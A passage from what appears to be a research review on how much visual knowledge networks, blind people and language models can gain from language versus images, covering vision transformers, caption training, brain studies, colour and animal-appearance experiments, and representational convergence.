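In October 2026, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, showed how much language can get in through the pixels. They tested whether image-only networks represent written words by meaning as well as by appearance. The difficulty is that a picture of a word also has a background, a font and a colour, all of which affect the embedding. They removed these influences in four steps:

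1. They printed a word, such as "germany", on 96 photographs that contained no other text, varying the font, size, colour and position.
2. For each picture they made a control, with the same background and a scrambled patch in place of the letters.
3. They subtracted the control's embedding from the word picture's embedding and averaged the 96 differences.
4. They subtracted the average result for all 1,561 items in their vocabulary, to remove whatever printed words have in common.

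In symbols, if *f* is the network, *x*ₛ + *w* is background *s* with word *w* printed on it, and *x*ₛ + *w̃* is its control, then

*d*(*w*) = (1/96) Σₛ [*f*(*x*ₛ + *w*) − *f*(*x*ₛ + *w̃*)], and the word's direction is *d*(*w*) minus the average of *d* over the vocabulary.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the word's pictures averaged [5, 3] and the controls averaged [4, 1]. The difference would be [1, 2]. If the average difference for the whole vocabulary were [1, 1], subtracting it would give the word's direction, [0, 1].

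Gjølbye and colleagues then looked for each word's ten nearest neighbours among the other 1,560 items. A country's capital would be among them by chance 0.6 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of words whose partner was among the ten.

| Network | Learned from | Capital | Synonym | Word one letter different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | Images | 60 | 10 | 62 |
| DINOv3-H | Images | 60 | 6 | 61 |
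| DINOv3-L | Images | 12 | 1 | 82 |
| DINOv3-B | Images | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| DINOv2-G | Images | 0 | 1 | 37 |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | Images | 0 | 1 | 55 |
| CLIP-B | Images and captions | 55 | 20 | 85 |
| Untrained network | Nothing | 2 | 1 | 33 |

Even the untrained network often placed words like "torch" and "touch" together, because pictures of the written words share most of their pixels. "Germany" and "Berlin" do not look alike, and the country and capital names shared about as many letters as random pairs of the same length. The two largest DINOv3 networks must therefore have learned something about what the names refer to, or at least which names go together. In DINOv3-H, the nearest neighbours of "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss", and the nearest neighbour of "porsche" was "ferrari". In CLIP, the nearest neighbour of "porsche" was "porch".

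The networks did much worse on synonyms. Networks trained on text identified 69 to 74 per cent of them when given the words as text, but no vision network, including CLIP, reliably placed a word closer to its synonym than to its opposite.

Gjølbye and colleagues also compared printed words with photographs of the things they name. In DINOv3-H, for more than half of 200 names, the direction for the word was closer to the average photograph of the right category than to the average for any of the other 999. The right category was among the ten closest for 65 per cent of the names, compared with 86 per cent in CLIP. Leaving out photographs with detectable text made almost no difference. The figure was only 33 per cent in the larger DINOv3-7B, even though DINOv3-H had learned from it, and Gjølbye and colleagues could not explain why.

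They also left open how the networks had learned any of this. DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where a word often appears beside the thing it names or beside related words. One likely route is that training matches crops of the same image. If one crop of a travel poster contains "Berlin" and another contains "Germany", training will push their embeddings together. Size alone is not enough, because DINOv2-G and the Web-DINO network have at least a billion parameters and showed no such structure. But Gjølbye and colleagues tested only the smallest Web-DINO, which had done worst on Fan and colleagues' reading questions, so the largest might do better.

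"Image-only" is therefore a poor synonym for "language-free", because a large network can learn part of a public language from pictures alone. DINOv2-G is good evidence against the objection, which a defender of linguistic supervision might raise, that such networks see well because they have learned to read. It showed almost no sign of representing what printed words mean, yet in Fan and colleagues' comparison a linear probe on its output classified 86.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. At its highest resolution, it also judged distance more accurately than any of the caption-trained networks.

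### What captions add

Captions still help, especially when training is short. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images with a much smaller vision transformer, showing each image 20 times. A linear probe recognised ImageNet's categories about equally well from both networks (65.8 per cent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO), but CLIP was far better at distinguishing car models (74.7 against 54.1 per cent) and better at distinguishing bird species (52.3 against 43.0).

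This may be because people who post photographs of cars often name the model, while training DINO to match crops of one photograph does less to make it represent small differences between car models. But DINO was slightly better at identifying flower species (80.7 against 78.7), so captions do not help with every fine distinction.

Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that one network treated as similar and the other as different. CLIP tended to group images with the same kind of object or the same printed text, and DINO grouped images with similar colours and styles. When the researchers attached the networks to a language model, CLIP scored 47.5 per cent on two tests of reading text in pictures, and DINO scored 40.0 per cent. Their scores were nearly equal on most other kinds of question.

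These results fit those of Fan and colleagues fairly well. In both studies, smaller networks read better when trained with captions. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on only 200 million images, counting repeats, while Fan and colleagues' Web-DINO needed far more training to catch up. Liu and colleagues also used identical settings for both methods, while Fan and colleagues used each method's own published settings. Captions seem to help a network learn early on which differences matter. It can learn many of them from images alone, but more slowly.

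The evidence on colour is harder to interpret. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 vision networks on the smallest differences in colour that people can see. For each of 18 reference colours, the researchers took 250 colours that people can't tell from it and 250 that they can. They checked how many of the first group were among the 250 colours whose embeddings were most similar to the reference colour's. Image-only networks generally did best, while caption-trained ones were at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. However, the best overlap score was about 0.22, and as the paper defines the score, choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would give about 0.33. The ranking therefore deserves little weight until someone explains why the scores are so low. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of 16 networks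 in which only CLIP models closely matched people's judgements of which colours look alike.

Language can also help a network that already has labels. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, pointed out that a label says only that a dog is not a fox and not a cup, and gives no hint that a dog looks more like a fox. A description of each category contains such hints. In their "explicit" method, a fixed language model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and the network minimises

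loss = classification error + *λ* · (1/*N*²) ‖*S*ᵥ − *S*ₗ‖².

For a batch of *N* images, *S*ᵥ holds the similarity between every two image embeddings, *S*ₗ holds the similarity between the descriptions of their categories, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. If a dog and a fox have an image similarity of 0.2 and a description similarity of 0.7, training moves the two image embeddings closer together. The "implicit" method passes the image features through a fixed part of a language model before they reach the classifier, and it has no such term.

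Explicit guidance raised accuracy from 58.7 to 65.6 per cent on a small version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of images, it added only 0.3 points when the network trained on all the training images, but five points when it trained on a fifth of them. Implicit guidance lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8 to 93.4 per cent, but it helped when the training images were misleading. In one test, nearly all the women in the training photographs were blonde and nearly all the men were not, so a network could tell them apart by hair colour. Accuracy for women who weren't blonde was 27.7 per cent without guidance, 47.7 with the explicit method and 53.8 with the implicit one.

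Language evidently helps most when the images are few or biased. But the networks without guidance had also learned from labels, so the study compares less language with more and can't show what language adds to a network trained without any.

### Seeing in order to act

Answering questions is an odd test for a network that has learned without words. Animals use vision mostly to move around and handle objects, and some machines now do the same with representations learned from video.

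I-JEPA learns from still images by predicting the embeddings of hidden regions, and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) extends this method to video. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the network learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Researchers tested it on Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people doing simple things with objects, such as pushing something from left to right. A probe on the network's output identified the action correctly in 77.3 per cent of clips. The objects vary from clip to clip, so the network can't rely on recognising them and has to represent how they move.

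In a second stage of training, the network learned from 62 hours of unlabelled video of robot arms to predict how a particular arm movement would change the embedding of a scene. To carry out a task, the program receives an image of the goal, predicts the outcome of many possible movements, and picks the one whose predicted embedding is closest to that of the goal. After the arm moves, the program receives a new image and repeats the process. The system could grasp and move objects in places it had not seen before, without training on the specific task.

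No step in this loop requires words, so it is better evidence of seeing without language than a score on written questions. People did supply the intermediate goals, such as an image of the arm holding the cup, so the robot didn't divide the longer task into steps itself. Language might well help with that, but it is a planning problem rather than a perceptual one.

Many other robots use a network built on a language model, which receives an instruction along with the camera image. The instruction doesn't always affect what the robot does. Xie and Alanwar tested one such system in a scene where only the instruction showed which task to do, and it did the right task in 97 per cent of trials. When they changed the instruction in scenes where the layout of the objects had always identified the task during training, the robot never followed the new instruction. A second system followed the new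 instruction in 28 per cent of trials and completed neither task in 42 per cent. Both systems still contained a network that had learned from text, so ignoring an instruction doesn't make their vision language-free.

### Captions and the human visual cortex

Even if machines can learn to see without captions, human vision might be more like that of a machine trained with them. Researchers test this by showing people photographs in a brain scanner, which records activity in thousands of small volumes of brain called voxels. They fit a weighted sum of the values in a network's embedding to each voxel's response to some of the photographs, then check how well it predicts the response to others. Alternatively, they test whether two photographs with similar embeddings also produce similar brain activity.

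*Natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP predicted up to 79 per cent of the variation in a voxel's responses. It did significantly better than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's labels. In comparisons that controlled for the amount and variety of data, both the language and the variety of the images contributed.

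*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models and found that the choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well they predicted the brain. Many models predicted it about equally well despite clearly different representations. Conwell and colleagues suspected that the usual methods are too flexible, since a weighted sum of hundreds of numbers can fit many things. If so, a small advantage for CLIP is weak evidence that the brain represents scenes as CLIP does.

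*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports striking evidence in favour of language. Eight people had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a brain scanner. Doerig and colleagues gave captions of the photographs to a language model that had never processed an image, and its embeddings predicted activity across the higher visual areas. They then trained a vision network to produce the caption embeddings from the pixels. Although the network learned from only 48,000 images, it matched activity in the visual areas near the underside of the brain better than 13 other models, including CLIP.

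A control network with the same design, trained on the same images to name the objects in each one, matched the brain less well. Object names are also words, so this control compares two kinds of linguistic supervision. The 13 competing models included networks that had learned from images alone, but these also differed in design and training images. The experiment shows that captions are a better training target than lists of objects, but leaves open whether an image-only method could do as well on the same photographs.

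*Monkey See, Model Knew* tests more directly what the match with captions means. The study compared the responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs, and language models accurately predicted visual activity in both species. Macaques have never learned a language, so language can't have shaped their visual cortex. A simpler explanation is that people write captions about the things in a scene that matter to them, and many of those things also matter to other primates.

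Later work on human brains mostly fits this explanation. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, found that caption embeddings predicted responses in face, body and place areas almost as well as image networks did. Long machine-written captions, which contained more visual detail, worked better than the short human ones used in earlier studies. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* found that most of the match was already predictable from a language model's first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words. Doerig and colleagues had found that whole captions worked better than averages of their separate words, so the two findings conflict on how much combination matters. Neither study supports a role for grammar, and Doerig and colleagues'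 language model gave nearly the same embeddings when they scrambled the word order.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examines what vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data have in common. The features that best matched the brain were those that nearly all the networks had learned. Keeping fewer than ten of these features per network hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Most of the match therefore doesn't depend on whether a network learned from captions.

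The best evidence that language affects the human visual cortex comes from stroke patients. In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied patients who had learned to see long before their strokes. In patients with more damage to the connection between visual cortex and a language region on the left side of the brain, visual activity resembled CLIP less and a network trained only on images more. The monkey results can't explain this difference, because it is between people with more and less intact connections. The finding is a correlation, and strokes rarely damage only one connection, but it is what one would expect if language feeds back into vision, as Lupyan proposed.

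## How much about appearances can be learned from text alone?

Even a vision network trained on captions learns from pixels, so researchers who want to know what language alone can teach study people born blind and language models trained only on text. Both can learn from language that a lemon is yellow and that red is closer to orange than to blue. Researchers disagree about how far such knowledge extends and whether it includes anything like the ability to see.

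### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, rather than just to the people who read its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for an adult who already speaks another language, because code-breakers do something similar by drawing on their own language and experience. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language. He argued that symbols need grounding, which is a connection to something other than more symbols.

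Harnad's proposal starts from two abilities, discrimination and identification. To discriminate is to judge whether two things are the same and, if not, how different they are. To identify is to give a thing the name of its category. Harnad thought that people discriminate between horses by comparing picture-like inner copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. He thought they identify a horse by using a reduced representation that keeps only the features that separate horses from everything else, and he suggested that a neural network could learn those features. Once a person has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, they could recognise a zebra they had never seen before from the formula "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

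The zebra example implies that once a few words are grounded, a system can learn the rest from descriptions. Some researchers doubt that even those few are necessary. According to Xie and Alanwar, Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and Søgaard argues that a system could probably learn from raw text what words refer to, because the statistics of which words occur together are stable across languages and match those of other kinds of data.

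Suppose a reader infers from text that words A and B are 1 unit apart in meaning, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 4 apart. Suppose red and orange look 1 unit apart, orange and green 3, and red and green 4. The distances match only if A is red, B is orange and C is green. If all the distances were equal, any of the six possible assignments would fit. Relations among words can therefore determine what the words refer to if the pattern is irregular enough.

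But matching words to colours requires both the distances between the words and the distances between the colours as people see them. A blind reader has only the first. The argument makes it plausible that text contains the structure of colour, but it gives that reader no way to tell whether the cup on the table is red.

*Language writ large* (2025), an article on ChatGPT and grounding, argues that language models completely lack this connection to the world, and suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints that emerge in language at a large scale. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) responds to such objections by arguing that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule these systems out as models of the mind, and that the important question is whether their representations differ measurably from those of a learner with senses.

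### What people born blind know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults who were blind from birth with 20 sighted adults. Each participant received cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by similarity of shape, then of skin texture, then of colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put the two in the same pile. They correlated these figures between the groups (1 means perfect agreement and 0 none).

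| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Individual blind people with sighted group, average | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Individual sighted people with sighted group, average | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| How consistently sighted people described their piles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The index in the last row rises when people use fewer words and agree on them. Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people describe briefly and in the same words. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Shape was the hardest to describe, yet blind and sighted people agreed about it most.

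Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. Blind participants' mistakes fit this account. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference can also be more accurate than sight. 55 per cent of blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while 75 per cent of sighted participants said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

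This strategy fails for colour because an animal's colour has little to do with what kind of animal it is. Polar bears, swans and sheep, for example, are all white. The piles blind participants made when sorting by colour correlated slightly with how closely the animals are related (0.21), while sighted participants' piles did not (0.03).

Another explanation, which goes back to John Locke, is that a blind person has felt round things, so "round" brings back an experience, but can only link "white" to other words. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. However, earlier studies found that blind adults know that red and orange are alike and both differ from blue and green. The blind participants therefore had trouble mainly with knowing which animal has which colour, and less with how colours relate.

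Only the colour results come close to testing language alone, since people can learn a lot about shape and texture by touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind people produced gestures for animals less often than sighted people did, but just as often for objects that people handle. Touch could explain this difference, since few blind people have handled an animal such as a rhinoceros.

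In a later experiment, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, which removed touch as a source of the answers. Pairs included a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped only one object do its job. Blind people's individual estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups' estimates closely followed separate ratings of how useful colour was to each object. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.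 The participant had learned about a visual property by reasoning about why people make things as they do.

### Similarity ratings from language models

A text-trained model is a purer test of what text alone can teach than a blind person, who can still touch things. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three OpenAI models, all now old, to rate how similar pairs of sounds, colours or tastes are. The models received written descriptions, such as a frequency for a tone or a six-character code for a colour. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with people's ratings.

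| | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human raters agreed at only 0.63. The models' similarity ratings also rose for notes an octave apart, which listeners hear as especially similar.

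Much of GPT-4's performance could come from the colour codes used as descriptions, which list amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), orange might be (255, 128, 0), and blue is (0, 0, 255). The straight-line distance from red is 128 units to orange and 361 to blue, so arithmetic is enough to rank these pairs without knowing how colours look. Marjieh and colleagues therefore replaced the codes with colour names, and GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. When they used words that people associate with each colour, it was 0.53. With images of the colours it was 0.77, no better than with the names.

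GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, and the colour judgments of both correlated with people's at more than 0.6. GPT-4 had also learned from images, which makes its results doubtful evidence of what can be learned from text alone. But its advantage over the older models was about as large for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour, so the images probably weren't the main reason for it.

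The models were less accurate at naming colours. When instructed in Russian, GPT-4 divided blues into *goluboy* and *siniy*, as Russian speakers do, and GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction. But GPT-4 chose "turquoise" for 46 of 330 standard colours, while people mostly chose it for 15. Its naming also got worse when the researchers wrote the same colours in a different numerical notation, though its similarity ratings did not. GPT-4's naming may have depended on web pages that list colour codes next to colour names.

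### Which features text recovers

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the results with existing ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales, such as how emotionally arousing a word is, did not mention a particular sense or movement. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were motor, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

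For a fair comparison, Xu and colleagues measured how well individual people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which a model's agreement with individuals was not detectably lower than their agreement with one another.

| | Learned from | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
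| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither of the two text-only models reached the human standard on any sensory or motor scale. Xu and colleagues also found that models with visual training were closer to people on vision-related scales, which suggests that images supply something text lacks. But GPT-4 was also newer and more capable than GPT-3.5 in other respects, and Gemini, though trained on images, did not reach the human standard on any sensory scale.

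The size of the sensory gap depends on the analysis. When Xu and colleagues combined the scales and compared which words each model treated as similar overall, the OpenAI models were only slightly worse on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, but much worse on motor features. For the Google models, both gaps were large. The motor result is more consistent, and the obvious explanation is that people seldom write down which muscles they use to pick a flower.

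These findings are compatible with the high correlations for pitch and colour. Musicians, physicists and designers have written at length about how tones and colours relate, but writers leave out how each sense is involved in thousands of ordinary words, which readers already know.

Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about colourful objects to GPT-4. Its estimates correlated with individual people's at about 0.5. On the differences within pairs, such as between the fairy tale book and the manual, its estimates agreed with those of blind people (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues describe this version as trained exclusively on text, but this conflicts with how Marjieh and Xu and their colleagues describe GPT-4, so the result is weaker evidence of what can be learned from language alone. One of GPT-4's explanations for the manual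 began "Most I've seen", although this version could not receive images, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

### What text training contributes before any images

A language model's text training may also matter when engineers later connect the model to a vision network. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100 experiments on this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on text alone. They then attached each model to the same vision network, trained the combination on a million captioned images and 3.5 million instructions, and tested it on the four categories of picture questions that Fan and colleagues had used. Because every step after the text training was the same, differences in the scores could be traced to the text.

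In one experiment, 16 models of the same size each learned from a single kind of text. The models that scored best on vision-centric questions had trained either on descriptions of the visible world, such as writing about food and the arts, or on text involving reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and academic papers, which contains little description of how things look.

Han and colleagues then varied the proportions of visual description and reasoning text. A small amount of visual description was essential, but adding more soon stopped helping, while the benefit of reasoning text continued to grow. They concluded that text training gives a model a general ability to reason, which transfers to pictures, and, separately, a weaker head start in perception, which comes from broad and varied text. Perception depended more on the vision network and on later training with images.

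This is good evidence that text prepares a model to use visual information, but weaker evidence that text supplies that information, because every score came from a system with a working vision network that had itself learned from captions. Text-only models show visual knowledge more directly when they write programs that draw recognisable scenes. Han and colleagues cite work in which a vision network trained on such drawings then worked on real photographs. The text must have contained a fair amount of information about shape and layout, though recognition required a second network that took pixels as input.

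### Do words and pictures have the same neighbours?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop similar representations because both kinds of data reflect the same world, and that the similarity increases as the networks grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, sentences and photographs are like those shadows, and large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produces them.

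The main evidence comes from a measure of whether two networks give things the same neighbours:

1. Researchers take *n* photographs with captions.
2. For each photograph *i*, they find the *k* other photographs whose embeddings in a vision network are closest. Call this set *V*ᵢ.
3. For its caption, they find the *k* closest captions in a language model. Call this set *L*ᵢ.
4. They count the photograph-caption pairs that appear in both sets, divide by *k*, and average over all the photographs.

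The agreement is (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*V*ᵢ ∩ *L*ᵢ| / *k*, where *V*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ are the two lists for photograph *i*, *k* is the length of each list, and *n* is the number of photographs. If *k* is 10 and the two lists for a photograph of a cup and a book share two members, that photograph scores 0.2. With 1,000 photographs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that agreement rose as language models became more capable, but it reached only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this was a strong match with some noise or a weak match.

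Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test on much larger collections. With *k* fixed, agreement collapsed, and they concluded that the networks share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest to the cup and the book might show any cluttered table. Among a million, all ten might show a cup beside a book, and the networks would have to agree on which of these were closest. A lower score on this stricter test doesn't mean that the networks have less in common. The lower score does support Koepke and colleagues' point about detail, because a short caption rarely records what distinguishes one such photograph from another.

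Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. One reason is that researchers often compare many pairs of layers and take the best score. A network with 24 layers and another with 32 form 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores will tend to be high even if the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs so that photographs no longer matched their captions, then checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores.

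After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of embeddings. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that it still increased with network size. But the distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. For example, a text model and an image model may both place lemons near oranges, but at different distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar structure can arise by accident and does not by itself determine what a representation is about.

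### From one set of words to the rest

A study from November 2026 tests whether the shared structure is good enough to use. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how internal states affect what networks output. For each word *t*, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a network's internal state most increases its tendency to produce that word:

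*v*ₜ = *J*ᵀ*u*ₜ.

Here *u*ₜ contains the weights the network uses to score the word at its output, and *J* is the effect of a change at an earlier layer on the final layer, averaged over many inputs. The researchers then looked for a single rotation that maps one network's directions onto another's. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "dog" and "cat" are [1, 0] and [0, 1] in one network, and [0, 1] and [−1, 0] in the other. A quarter turn maps the first pair onto the second. If "fox" is [0.8, 0.6] in the first network, the same turn gives a predicted direction of [−0.6, 0.8] in the second, and researchers can check whether that direction works there.

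Directions learned from text alone can often change what a vision model recognizes. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model that had only ever processed text. They rotated it and added it to the image patches of a vision-language model that was processing a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. Since that model had learned from paired images and text, they also tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. They fitted the rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others, after leaving out close relatives of the test categories. A rotated word direction raised the score of the right category above almost all the others.

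This can be consistent with Gröger and colleagues' finding of little global agreement, because Murphy and Brostow compared one direction per word or category, while the earlier tests compared individual photographs and captions. Two networks can represent the relation between elephants and dogs similarly even if they represent the relation between two photographs of the same elephant differently. The classifiers had also learned the boundaries between categories from human labels. A network trained only on images would have been a harder test, though Gjølbye and colleagues' largest image-only networks did place some printed names near the things they name.

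Researchers could find the rotation only by using information that text leaves out. They knew which category in the classifier was called "dog", and the same for several hundred others. This is close to Harnad's zebra example, in which, once enough words have visual counterparts, relations learned from text help to match the rest. A model with no such counterparts could have a complete and accurate account of how colours resemble one another and still be unable to discriminate or identify any. When GPT-3.5 compared two colours, it used codes that a person or a program had already produced by measuring them. Its ability to distinguish the codes for two reds that no human eye could tell apart shows skill with codes rather than colour perception.

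### A four-year-old's visual data

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that text is too small a source, whatever its structure. In early 2024 he compared a large language model's training text with what a child sees in four years. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in that time, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. LeCun estimated that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, which gives

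16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

For the text, LeCun multiplied 10¹³ tokens by 2 bytes to get 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child had received more than 50 times as much. In later talks, he reduced the rate to 1 byte per fibre per second, which cuts the child's total tenfold to 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He also raised the text estimate to 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes. The child then receives about 1.3 times as much data as the model. The later estimates still support the claim that a small child's visual input is comparable in size to the public text used to train a model, but not that it is much larger.

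The lower rate is probably closer to the truth. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs, that a human retina sends about 10⁷ bits per second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits, or 1.25 bytes, per second for each fibre.

It is harder to infer from the number of bytes how much information a learner can use. At this rate, a child staring at a blank wall for a minute would receive about 150 million bytes, nearly all of them predictable from the first second. LeCun has replied that self-supervised learning depends on such redundancy, because a network can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible parts contain clues to it. He is right, but the redundancy also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

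At the other extreme, Xie and Alanwar report that everything a person does amounts to about 10 bits of information per second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to 72 million bytes, about 2 million times less than the retinal estimate for both eyes. This is too low as a measure of learning, because the visual system can adapt to far more than a person can act on at any moment. The usable amount lies somewhere between the two estimates. Text has the advantage that people have already selected what to write. For example, "Polar bears are white" takes 21 bytes and summarises many observations.

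Adults born blind share most of sighted people's knowledge about the size, shape and texture of animals, even though they have missed roughly nine-tenths of the usual sensory input. That fraction is based on older estimates, collected by Xie and Alanwar, that vision carries about ten times as much information as touch and a hundred times as much as hearing. Blind adults' largest gap is in the colours of particular animals, which could be listed on a single page. Text-trained models have largely closed this gap. Hauptman and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls.

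## Do vision-language models see what they cannot name?

Connecting a language model to a vision network gives the language model information about a particular scene that its text training could not supply. But the vision-language model still answers in words, and training mostly rewards it for producing the right words. It might therefore see things that have names quite well and other things poorly.

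### How a picture enters a language model

Designs differ in detail, but most vision-language models process a picture and a question in four steps:

1. A vision network computes a list of numbers for each patch of the picture.
2. A small network called an adapter converts each list to the length that the language model uses for its word embeddings. Some adapters also merge neighbouring patches to save computation.
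3. The program places the converted lists in one sequence with the embeddings of the words in the question.
4. The language model's layers exchange information among all the items in the sequence through attention. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Nothing in this design forces the model to turn the picture into words before working on it, but training may still favour whatever has a name. If *v* is the picture, *x* the question and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on the tokens of the correct answer, the usual loss is

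loss = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

Only text tokens contribute to the loss. If the answer is "a cup and a book", tracking the exact curve of the cup's handle does nothing to lower it. In *VIVAS*, Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models therefore learn to discard such details. They added 150,000 visual codes to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to predict each picture's codes as well as the text. In a short training run, this raised the model's scores on all 12 tests they reported, for example from 51.0 to 56.3 on a test of two-dimensional vision.

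Codes from a network trained only to reconstruct pixels lowered all 12 scores. Kan and colleagues attribute this to the codes' lack of any connection with text. The successful codes combined features from DINOv3, which was trained only on images, with features from a network trained on captions. This comparison doesn't show that codes based on DINOv3 alone would fail, because reconstructing pixels is only one way to learn from images.

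Visual detail can also disappear before it reaches the language model. Xie and Alanwar cite CLIP-based models that wrongly answered basic questions about pairs of images that any person can tell apart but CLIP cannot. The adapter may lose detail too. In other cases the detail reaches the language model but does not affect the answer, or the model misdescribes the image while reasoning and then relies on that description. As with left and right in CLIP, a probe can help distinguish these cases.

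### Matching points, shapes and faces

In 2025, Stephanie Fu and colleagues found that the internal states of vision-language models often contained enough information to solve a visual task even when the models answered wrongly. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Shahgir, Chen and colleagues asked whether this happens mainly with things that have no name.

The model received two pictures, one with a marked reference point or object and the other with four candidates labelled A to D. It had to choose the candidate that matched the reference, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the direct test, the model had to give a letter immediately. In another test, it could write out its reasoning first.

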